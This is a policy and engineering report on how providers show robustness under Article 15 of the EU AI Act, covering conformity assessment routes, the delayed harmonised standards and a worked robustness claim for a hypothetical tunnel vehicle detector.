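# Evidence of robustness in conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

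## What the AI Act asks of robustness and who checks it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices and imposes requirements on a longer list of systems, which it calls high-risk. These requirements cover data, documentation, human oversight and, in Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Roughly speaking, a robust system keeps working when something in or around it goes wrong. Somebody must show that a high-risk system meets these requirements before it goes on sale, a procedure the Act calls conformity assessment.

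The provider does most of the work. This is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. This report uses "assessor", a term the Act does not define, for whoever judges the provider's evidence, because different people do this for different systems. The assessor is often the provider's own staff, but for some systems it is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. After the sale, it may be a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products already in circulation.

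A hypothetical company illustrates these duties. It sells a camera system for road tunnels, with software that detects stopped vehicles in the video and raises an alarm in the control room so that operators can close the lane before another driver hits them.

### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first concerns products covered by the EU legislation listed in Annex I of the Act, such as toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The second concerns the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services,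 law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

The tunnel system falls under point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. According to the European Commission's service desk for the Act, these components are included because their failure could endanger lives and disrupt social and economic activity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined "safety component" because the old wording risked covering systems with little bearing on safety. A component now qualifies if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them, regardless of the provider's intent. The tunnel system meets both tests, but the same cameras sold only to count cars for a traffic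 survey would most likely meet neither.

Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The tunnel company would struggle to use this exception. The service desk concludes that none of the exceptions apply to an AI system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres, given its direct safety function, and a detector of stopped vehicles does much the same job. This is an argument by analogy, and the guidance behind it has limited weight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are by their own terms not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

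### The duties in Article 15

The 2026 amendment did not change Article 15. The article's current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that incorporates the changes. The article has five paragraphs, and some papers misnumber them, so citations are worth checking against the text.

Under the general duty in Article 15(1), a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The lifecycle requirement makes the evidence harder to produce, because a test in the week before launch shows only how the system performed that week.

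Paragraph 4 deals with accidents. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The only technical means the paragraph names is redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. In a tunnel, that could be a second camera on the same stretch of road, or a warning to the control room that a camera no longer provides a usable image. The duty therefore applies to the whole system, not just the trained model. A provider with a mediocre model and a good fallback may well satisfy paragraph 4 better than one with an excellent model and no fallback. Providers of systems that continue to learn after sale must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later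 operation.

Paragraph 5 requires the system to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Providers must also take measures, "where appropriate", against AI-specific threats, which include data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Data poisoning is tampering with the training data, and model poisoning is tampering with pre-trained components that the developers build on. Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately altered to make the model fail.

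Paragraph 3 covers only accuracy, requiring the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 3 of the Act defines some seventy terms, but not accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, so their meaning has to come from how Article 15 uses them. For the tunnel system, accuracy is how often it is right in ordinary conditions, with a clean lens, working lamps and normal traffic. Robustness is how much of that performance it keeps when there is soot on the lens, a lamp fails, video frames drop or a lorry carries an odd load. Cybersecurity is how much it keeps when someone tries to make the system fail, for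 example by sticking a printed pattern on the back of a van or slipping doctored footage into the training data.

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" more loosely than the Act does, and commonly apply it to adversarial examples. The Act covers those in paragraph 5 of Article 15, among the cybersecurity measures. A lawyer who reads "robust" in a test report may therefore take it to refer to a different requirement than the engineer meant.

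Evidence of compliance with one paragraph gives little support for compliance with the other. Suppose the company's detector works through a whole winter in a sooty tunnel. Soot settles regardless of the model's weak points, whereas an attacker searches for them, so an assessor can infer almost nothing from that winter about whether an attack would succeed. Likewise, a model that withstands every printed pattern may still fail when condensation covers the lens. A file with only one kind of test therefore leaves one of these paragraphs of Article 15 unsupported.

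Article 42 of the Act also treats robustness and cybersecurity separately. A system with a certificate under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. The 2026 amendment added a paragraph on the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which governs the security of products with digital elements. A system that fulfils the conditions in that law also counts as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Neither provision covers robustness, so a tunnel company that qualified under both would still have to make its full case for robustness to the assessor under Article 15(4).

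### How robust is robust enough

The Act sets no metric for robustness and no minimum score. Article 15(2) requires the Commission only to encourage benchmarks and measurement methodologies, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but the provider chooses them.

The law requires "appropriate" robustness but sets no numerical threshold. Article 8 partly clarifies what is appropriate by requiring compliance to take into account the system's intended purpose, the "generally acknowledged state of the art" on AI, and the provider's own risk management.

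The provider has a good deal of control over the intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the tunnel company's documents limit the system to lit tunnels, an assessor has little ground to demand full performance in the dark. But if the company's brochure advertises reliable detection in smoke, then smoke is part of the intended purpose, and the company needs evidence that the system detects reliably in it.

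Under the state-of-the-art standard, an assessor can hardly insist on a level of robustness that no known method attains, which limits the phrase "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4. A provider can also hardly excuse a weakness that its competitors routinely fix. The Act does not define the "generally acknowledged state of the art". "Generally acknowledged" suggests common professional knowledge more than the latest laboratory results, though only the Court of Justice could settle that. It is also unclear whether a system already in use must keep pace as methods improve. Article 15 requires consistent performance over the lifecycle, which is a weaker demand than steady improvement.

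Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same test results show an appropriate level of robustness. Harmonised standards should reduce such disagreement, but they are late. These are European standards that bring a presumption of conformity once the Official Journal has published their references.

### Who the assessor is

Article 43 decides who judges a system before it goes on sale. The answer depends on how the system came to be high-risk.

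| High-risk system | Procedure | Assessor before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including the tunnel system | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider's own staff | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, point 1: biometrics | Internal control or third-party assessment (Annex VII) | The provider's own staff or a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, Section A | The procedure in the product's own legislation | A notified body, or the manufacturer where that legislation allows it | 2 August 2028 |

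Under internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the development process and the plans for monitoring after sale match that documentation. No notified body takes part, so nobody outside the company has to look at the tunnel system's robustness evidence before the system goes live in the first tunnel. The public will not find the system in the EU database of high-risk systems either, because Article 49 requires critical infrastructure systems to be registered at national level.

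A company that has spent years on a product may be a poor judge of it. The Act partly recognises this in Article 43(6), which empowers the Commission to move the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to third-party assessment. In deciding whether to do so, the Commission must weigh how well internal control prevents harm against whether notified bodies have the capacity to take on the work. Until it uses that power, the quality of the assessment depends on how honestly the provider interprets its own tests.

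Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, face a stricter rule. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards in full or, where available, common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, so the late standards directly affect who assesses a system. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, can order or run further tests, and either issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons. The provider may pick any notified body, except for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, where a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

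For regulated products, the Act adds its requirements to an existing assessment procedure. The notified body that examines a lift or a medical device examines the robustness of its AI in the same assessment. The European Union's 2026 regulation lets bodies notified under product law do this on certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The regulation also clarifies that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If product law lets a manufacturer that has applied harmonised standards assess its own product, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Cars, aircraft, trains and, since the amendment, machinery are listed separately in Section B of Annex I. Only a small part of the Act applies to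 them, and their own sectoral laws are to adopt matching requirements.

Certificates are valid for at most five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems. On every assessment route, a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, even when the system keeps learning in use.

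### When the judgement proves wrong

The provider is responsible for compliance on all routes, even when a notified body has issued a certificate. It assumes this responsibility under Article 47 by drawing up an EU declaration of conformity. The provider must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years and must demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. In the tunnel case, an outsider may read the test reports for the first time after such a request, perhaps following a crash.

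Under Article 20, a provider that considers its system out of conformity, or has "reason to consider" it so, must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. A company that ignores repeated missed vehicles in its logs therefore cannot defend itself by saying it never concluded that the system was out of conformity. If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, in proportion to the fault, unless the provider fixes the problem by a set deadline. Member states also set penalties, which may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures.

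One missed vehicle does not show that the assessment was wrong. An "appropriate level" of robustness allows for some failures, and Article 9 permits residual risk that is judged acceptable. After a crash, the authority has to determine whether failures of that kind, at that rate and in those conditions, were within the limits the provider claimed in its file, which it cannot do if the file is vague.

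### When the duties begin

The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, or a year later for products under Annex I. The 2026 regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. The reasons given in its recitals for the delay are missing standards, common specifications and guidance, and national authorities that did not yet exist. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028.

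The Act applies to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Selling a single unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. If the tunnel company sells its first system in November 2027, it can keep selling that design without a conformity assessment. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Many road tunnels have a public operator, so the company's exemption may last less than three years.

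### The kinds of evidence

An assessor can use five kinds of evidence of robustness. Tests on held-out data, which the developers kept out of training and tuning, measure how often the finished system fails on inputs like those expected in use. Tests under changed conditions repeat the measurement with dirt, noise, poor light or a tunnel that the developers never filmed. In adversarial testing, people or programs search for inputs that make the system fail. Certified bounds are mathematical guarantees that no alteration within a stated set changes the model's output on a given input. Documented arguments, of which the assurance case is the most structured form, connect the test results and design records to the claim that the system is robust enough for its purpose.

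## Which standards exist and what following them proves

The Act prescribes no test method or pass mark for robustness, so a tunnel company could gather all five kinds of evidence and still not know whether it had enough. In EU product law, harmonised standards usually supply that detail, and a company that follows one can point to an agreed method instead of defending its own. So far, only one such standard has legal effect under the Act. It covers quality management, and experts are still working on the one for robustness.

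### From request to citation

The process starts with a formal request from the European Commission, which in May 2023 asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC) to deliver standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the request to match the final text of the Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament's research service.

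JTC 21, a joint committee of the two organisations, writes the drafts. Its experts join through their national standards bodies, according to the European Commission's guidance on AI standards. Commission officials attend meetings but do no drafting. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that "shall" in a standard creates a requirement, while "should" creates only a recommendation. Each draft also has an Annex Z, which maps its clauses to the articles of the Act, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping.

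The draft then goes to public enquiry. Anyone from a country with a CEN or CENELEC member may comment, even if they don't belong to the national standards organisation, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The national bodies normally hold a formal vote before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a draft with a positive enquiry result could skip the formal vote (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version, so a standard may be published with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

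A published standard brings a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed its text against the Act, found it satisfactory, and cited it in the Official Journal.

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only standard for the Act known to have completed all these steps. It was published in July 2026. SGS, a certification company, welcomed the publication on 22 July in *EN 18286* (2026), and the publishers confirmed it on 30 July in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Two other sources give later dates. A catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 4 August 2026 but still lists the standard as unpublished, so that date was probably a forecast. The European Parliament's research service gives October.

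The citation of EN 18286 gave the standard legal effect on 14 October 2026, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, from the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, also reports the citation and dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. A company that adopted the standard on the day it came out therefore had to wait nearly three months for any legal benefit.

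### What the presumption covers

Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform with the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because a public authority that doubts the system must disprove conformity. If the tunnel company followed such a standard, it would have to show that it had done so, and the authority would then have to show that the system still fell short of the law. Without a standard, the company would have to persuade the authority that its choice of tests was adequate.

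The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard itself covers. In the 2025 request, the Commission requires every standard to list in Annex Z any relevant requirements that it omits or covers only in part. A clause that only refers to another standard may not be presented as covering what that standard covers. Suppose a future robustness standard covered faults and backup systems but not feedback loops. A tunnel company whose detector kept learning after sale would have to prove by other means that it controlled those loops. An assessor should therefore read Annex Z before giving any weight to a claim that a system "complies with the standard".

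An authority can rebut the presumption by showing that the provider did not follow the standard, for instance because it tested an older version of the software than the one it sold. It can also show that the system fails the legal requirement even though the provider followed every clause. Article 79 allows for this second case, since an authority that finds a system non-compliant can name shortcomings in the harmonised standard as the cause. A member state or the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard under the EU's standardisation regulation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. Article 82 lets an authority demand corrective action even for a compliant system if that system endangers people.

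Following a standard proves that the provider used a method the drafters agreed on and the Commission accepted. How much this shows about the system depends on the method. Compliance would be direct evidence of performance if the standard required a fixed test with a fixed threshold. If the standard only required the provider to choose suitable tests and document them, compliance would be evidence of good practice, and the assessor would still have to examine the results.

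### What the Commission could do instead

Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if two conditions are met. First, CEN and CENELEC must have refused a request, missed its deadline, or delivered standards that depart from the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard covering the requirements in question, and the Commission must not expect one to be published within a reasonable period.

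For robustness, the missed deadline already satisfies the first condition. The second can be disputed while JTC 21 is working on a standard, because the Act does not define how long a "reasonable period" is.

Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but a provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. A provider that doesn't follow a harmonised standard only has to show that it meets the Act. The Commission must also repeal common specifications once a standard on the same requirements is cited in the Official Journal. Switching to this route would still require Commission officials to settle the questions about test methods that have delayed the committee.

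### What the request asks for on robustness

The request devotes two sentences to robustness. In them, the European Commission asks for robustness specifications, which must "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(4). Deliberate attacks come under a separate item on cybersecurity, tied to Article 15(5).

The Commission's request gives much more detail on accuracy than on robustness. Providers must select, declare, measure and validate their accuracy metrics, and the standards must, where justified, include metrics for particular kinds of system. The request contains no matching instruction for robustness, so JTC 21 could cover every element of Article 15(4) without naming any robustness metrics.

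Some general provisions of the request limit that freedom. Where applicable, a harmonised standard must include testing methods, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable ways to check compliance. The standards must offer at least a range of technical options for a provider to choose from based on its system's purpose. They may include specifications for particular sectors, but the Commission does not require any for robustness.

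The request also defines "state of the art", which the Act does not. In these standards, the term means technical capability that is based on consolidated findings and accepted in the field as good practice. It does not necessarily include research still at the experimental stage. The definition binds the drafters and not the courts, but it supports reading the Act's own phrase to mean common professional knowledge.

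### Where the standards stand in December 2026

The robustness standard has changed places in the plan. It began as half of a document on accuracy and robustness, Part 2 of a series on trustworthy AI. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, described that document as a set of general requirements with a method for adapting them to particular domains. Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed the joint part in November 2025. By July 2026, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), Part 2 had become a standard on transparency, and the list of major projects had no entry for robustness. A separate project for Part 5, prEN 18229-5, on robustness alone, began on 4 August 2026 according to DIN, whose entry listed no draft. (The letters "pr" mark a standard that is not yet final.)

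The change can mislead people searching the catalogues. Another DIN entry lists a draft of Part 2, dated January 2027, under the old title "Accuracy and robustness". Its abstract describes a standard on transparency, so it is almost certainly not the robustness draft.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 | Yes, for what it covers |
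| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Separate project since August 2026 | No |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development | No |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development | No |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development | No |
| CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1 | Overview of robustness assessment for neural networks | Published December 2023 | No |

The table's entries for the unfinished standards come from the Luxembourg list of July and from the European Parliament's research service, which on 21 October 2026 described everything except EN 18286 as still in development. The last row is a technical report, which Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) describes as background on existing methods. It can help a provider choose a test, but it cannot give a presumption of conformity because it contains only guidance. The same is true of prCEN/CLC/TR 18347, a planned overview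 of the whole set of standards, as its summary in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* shows.

CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the delayed standards available by the end of 2026. It now looks as if the robustness standard will miss that date, and even December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply, will be tight. EN 18286 took a little under a year to go from enquiry, which was still some weeks away in mid-October 2025, to citation in October 2026. At roughly that pace, the robustness draft would have to enter its enquiry around the turn of the year to be cited before the rules apply. Skipping the formal vote would save some time, but a difficult Commission review could easily add more than that.

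A European standard counts as harmonised only if it is written in response to a Commission request, and the current request expires on 28 February 2027. If JTC 21 needs more time, the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request, as it did in 2025.

The process has drawn complaints about transparency as well as speed. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). In October, the Commission proposed making European standard-setting faster and giving smaller companies a larger part in it, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Those proposals will probably come too late to help with the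 current drafts.

### Showing robustness without a cited standard

If the high-risk rules take effect before the Official Journal has cited a robustness standard, the tunnel company must still show that its system is appropriately robust under Article 15, but without the presumption of conformity. Annex IV of the Act, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires a provider that has applied no harmonised standards to describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements, and to list any other standards or technical specifications it used. Under Article 17, its quality management system must also set out how the provider will ensure compliance where standards are missing or incomplete.

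The company has to justify choices that a standard might have settled. It has to explain why it tested for soot and lamp failure, how it measured the loss of performance and why it considers the remaining failures acceptable. It may draw on international standards, the technical report on neural networks or a draft European standard. Using these shows that it did not invent its methods to suit its product, and they can serve as evidence of the state of the art, but the company still bears the burden of proof.

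EN 18286 helps only with the company's check of its own quality management system, which is a different part of the assessment. A well-run company can still sell a fragile detector, so an EN 18286 certificate should count as almost no evidence of robustness.

The gap also affects who assesses biometric systems, because their providers can choose internal control only if there are harmonised standards or common specifications to apply. Unless one or the other covers robustness by December 2027, the provider of a face recognition system will have to use a notified body, however good its own tests are. This is a sensible precaution, because outside scrutiny takes the place of an agreed method. But the notified body will have no cited robustness standard either, so it will have to judge the evidence directly against the Act's text.

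The tunnel company faces the same gap but keeps internal control, so it will choose its own tests and judge its own results.

### General standards or sector-specific ones

A finished standard might still leave most of these choices to the company. JTC 21 is mainly writing general standards, which apply to AI systems in all sectors. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that such standards are too vague to guide robustness testing. In their view, a system can be called robust only after someone specifies which aspect of performance must hold and under which perturbations, meaning changes to an input or its conditions.

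The evidence for this is two studies of medical image classifiers. Both used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease, and both measured how well it separated sick from healthy cases before and after a perturbation. The first, on kidney cancer, tested the model against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The second, on tuberculosis, trained a model on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Similar products were therefore tested for robustness in very different ways.

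The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The two teams ran different tests partly because they were studying different things, but a kidney cancer classifier will also have to process images from unfamiliar hospitals, and someone might well attack a tuberculosis classifier. A good general standard could have required both teams to consider both dangers. The argument of Tamponi and colleagues still holds for the size of the drop in performance that a hospital should accept, which such a standard could not have specified.

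As a remedy, they propose general standards that would define terms and principles, and domain-specific standards that would list the relevant perturbations and guide providers to suitable tests. A repository run by the standards organisations would collect good methods and let providers propose new ones, so that the guidance could change faster than the standards.

In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), argues that a small number of standards should set the core requirements for all sectors, with additions for particular sectors or types of system only where necessary. The JRC concedes that a standard may not be able to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It instead expects standards to give clear criteria for choosing robustness measures and the technical conditions for measuring and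 reporting robustness. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that any text can be both this general and this clear.

Bisconti and Galisai, researchers at Sapienza University of Rome, propose that general standards define the process, the families of tests and the form of the evidence, while sector profiles add the metrics, operating conditions and thresholds. A hospital profile and a railway profile could then use the same test of how a system handles unfamiliar data but set different thresholds for passing it. Bisconti and Galisai also want safety-relevant results to include confidence intervals, and want laboratories to report how much their results vary between runs.

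Both papers favour layers, and differ mostly over how much to leave to the upper one. The choice affects how easily results can be compared and how well the tests fit each product. If every provider designs its own tests, each set may fit its product well, but an assessor cannot tell whether one tunnel detector copes with soot better than another. A common test allows that comparison but may miss the condition that defeats a particular system. A fixed list of tests also encourages providers to tune their products to it. If the list is part of a cited standard, a provider whose system fails in a way the drafters did not foresee still benefits from the presumption of conformity, at least until an authority proves the failure.

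Bisconti and Galisai's plan is more workable for the next few years, because JTC 21 has not yet finished one general standard on robustness, and a full set of domain standards for the eight areas of Annex III would take far longer. Common rules for running and reporting tests would let assessors compare evidence even without common thresholds. But the worry about vagueness is most serious for systems that stay under internal control. A notified body can object when a provider leaves a difficult perturbation out of its tests, but the tunnel company's own staff may have little reason to. For tunnels, a short profile that fixed a few levels of soot and a maximum rate of missed vehicles at each would remove much of the company's discretion over testing, and the company could still add tests for hazards specific to its sites.

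## Turning the legal duty into a claim that can be tested

Before the tunnel company tests its detector, it has to decide what result would count as a failure. The Act's phrase "appropriate level" does not settle this, and neither does any cited standard. The company therefore writes a robustness claim, a testable statement of which performance must hold, under which perturbations, within what tolerance and with what confidence. The example is invented, including all its figures, but a real claim could take the same form:

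> In the declared conditions, the system misses at most 2% of stopped vehicles, at 95% confidence. A wet lens raises the miss rate by at most 3 percentage points.

### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues call the two parts of such a claim "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". For the tunnel system, the first is the share of stopped vehicles it misses, and the second is water on the lens.

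They draw on an earlier and more formal account. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation between a target, which must stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. The domain is the range of changes to the modifier that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move in response. As a formula, the target T is robust to the modifier M if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

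where D is the domain, α is the tolerance, and d measures the distance between the target's original and changed values.

| Term | In the tunnel claim |
|---|---|
| Target | Share of stopped vehicles missed |
| Modifier | Water on the lens |
| Domain | Drops covering up to 20% of the glass |
| Tolerance | A rise of 3 percentage points |

This "domain" is a range of changes. It differs from the operating domain, which is the range of inputs and conditions in which the provider says the system will work.

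The condition "for every m" requires the miss rate to stay within the tolerance at each degree of wetness up to 20%, so a good average over light and heavy wetting is not enough. The "do" means that someone sets the modifier deliberately and changes nothing else. If the company only compared rainy days with dry ones, it would mix the effect of a wet lens with the effects of spray, headlights and slower traffic.

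The definition covers only how much performance changes between conditions. A detector that misses 60% of stopped vehicles whether its lens is dry or wet is therefore perfectly robust to water, even though it is useless. For this reason, Tamponi and colleagues assume that the provider has already established how well the system performs in standard conditions. In the tunnel claim, the 2% limit serves this purpose, although under the Act it belongs to accuracy. The definition also contains no confidence level, because it describes the system's actual behaviour. The company sees only a sample of that behaviour, so it has to add a confidence level.

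### Describing the conditions

The company first takes the operating domain from the intended purpose in its own documents. The declared domain covers one-way road tunnels with working lights, fixed cameras four to six metres above the road, vehicles up to 150 metres away, and a clean, dry lens.

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), a critique of the draft Act, explains that such precision matters because testers can draw a random sample only from a precisely defined domain. If the company had written "normal operating conditions", nobody could say whether a clip from a dim tunnel belonged in the test.

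A narrow domain makes a claim easier to meet and less useful. The company could exclude motorcycles, bends and every tunnel built before 1990, and then report a low miss rate for the rest. An assessor should compare the declared domain with the sales material and with the tunnels where customers will install the system.

The system also needs a way to handle conditions outside its domain. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems by statistical testing, suggests a monitor that detects when conditions leave the tested range and switches to a fallback. In the tunnel, the camera could report that its image is unusable once drops cover more than 20% of the glass.

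### Listing what can go wrong

The perturbations should come from the risk analysis that the Act already requires. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. It must also evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse and any risks found through monitoring after sale.

The company can trace each hazard to the harm it could cause. For example, lorries entering in the rain throw spray onto the cameras near the portal, the image blurs, the software misses a stalled car, and the next driver hits it. Foreseeable misuse adds other cases, such as when an operator saves money by cleaning the lenses half as often as the instructions require.

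According to Tamponi and colleagues, the use case, the data and the model determine which perturbations matter. The use case makes spray and soot relevant. Because the data are images, the perturbations take forms such as blur and noise, whereas a system that reads text would face typing errors. The model matters because different designs have different weaknesses. For instance, a detector that follows movement from frame to frame may suffer more from dropped frames than one that examines single images.

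The company needs to state a severity for each item on the list, as with the 20% limit for water, and record a reason for each omission. For deliberate attacks, it needs a threat model, which describes what an attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have.

### Choosing what to measure

The choice of measure depends on which errors do the most harm. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should block some harmless videos if that keeps harmful ones out, while a shop may accept false alerts in order to catch most thieves. A detection system in a tunnel is more like the shop's, because an operator can check a false alarm by glancing at a screen, while someone can die if the system misses a real incident.

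The company therefore measures misses, counting a vehicle as missed if it has stood in a traffic lane for 10 seconds without an alarm. A system that raised the alarm constantly would miss nothing, so the company also allows at most one false alarm per tunnel per week at the same settings.

A low overall miss rate can hide a dangerously high one for a particular subgroup. If motorcycles made up 5% of stopped vehicles, the system could miss 20% of them and 1% of other vehicles and still have an overall miss rate of 1.95%. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) ask whether a system should have to meet its threshold for every relevant subgroup. An assessor could fairly demand a separate limit for motorcycles, because their riders have no bodywork to protect them.

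The threshold and the test results must also be in the same unit. In their worked example of an emergency braking camera for cars, Levy and Perl use a threshold from aviation of one failure per billion hours of operation. But their test measures the share of altered images that the model gets wrong, and they compare the two figures without converting either. The tunnel company avoids this problem by expressing both its threshold and its results as a share of stopped vehicles.

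### Deriving the threshold from the harm

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk, both for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not define an acceptable level. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, published as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but also specifies no acceptable levels. The German public enquiry on the draft was due to run until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

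The draft does treat risk as a matter of how probable a harm is and how severe, so a provider can work backwards from the harm. Suppose that a typical tunnel has 200 stopped vehicles a year, and that one missed vehicle in 100 leads to a serious collision before anyone notices it. Suppose also that the company, after talking to tunnel operators, accepts at most one such collision per tunnel in 20 years, or 0.05 a year. The highest acceptable miss rate is then

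0.05 ÷ (200 × 0.01) = 0.025, or 2.5%

This 2.5% has to cover both dry and wet lenses. Levy and Perl propose a risk budget for this purpose: multiply the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs, then add up the results. Their braking camera has separate budgets for glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. If one stop in ten happens while the tunnel camera's lens is wet, the claim permits an overall miss rate of

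0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 5% = 2.3%

where 5% is the 2% limit plus the 3 points allowed for water. That leaves 0.2 points for perturbations without a limit of their own, such as a failed lamp. If the lens were wet at more than one stop in six, the claim would exceed the budget.

The acceptable miss rate is very sensitive to the assumptions. If one missed vehicle in 50 led to a serious collision, it would fall to 1.25%, and the company's claim would be too lenient. The company can count stops from tunnel logs, but the probability that a missed vehicle leads to a serious collision is hard to estimate because such collisions are rare. The acceptable number of collisions is a value judgement. That judgement depends partly on how many tunnels the company equips, because one serious collision per tunnel every 20 years amounts to five a year across 100 tunnels.

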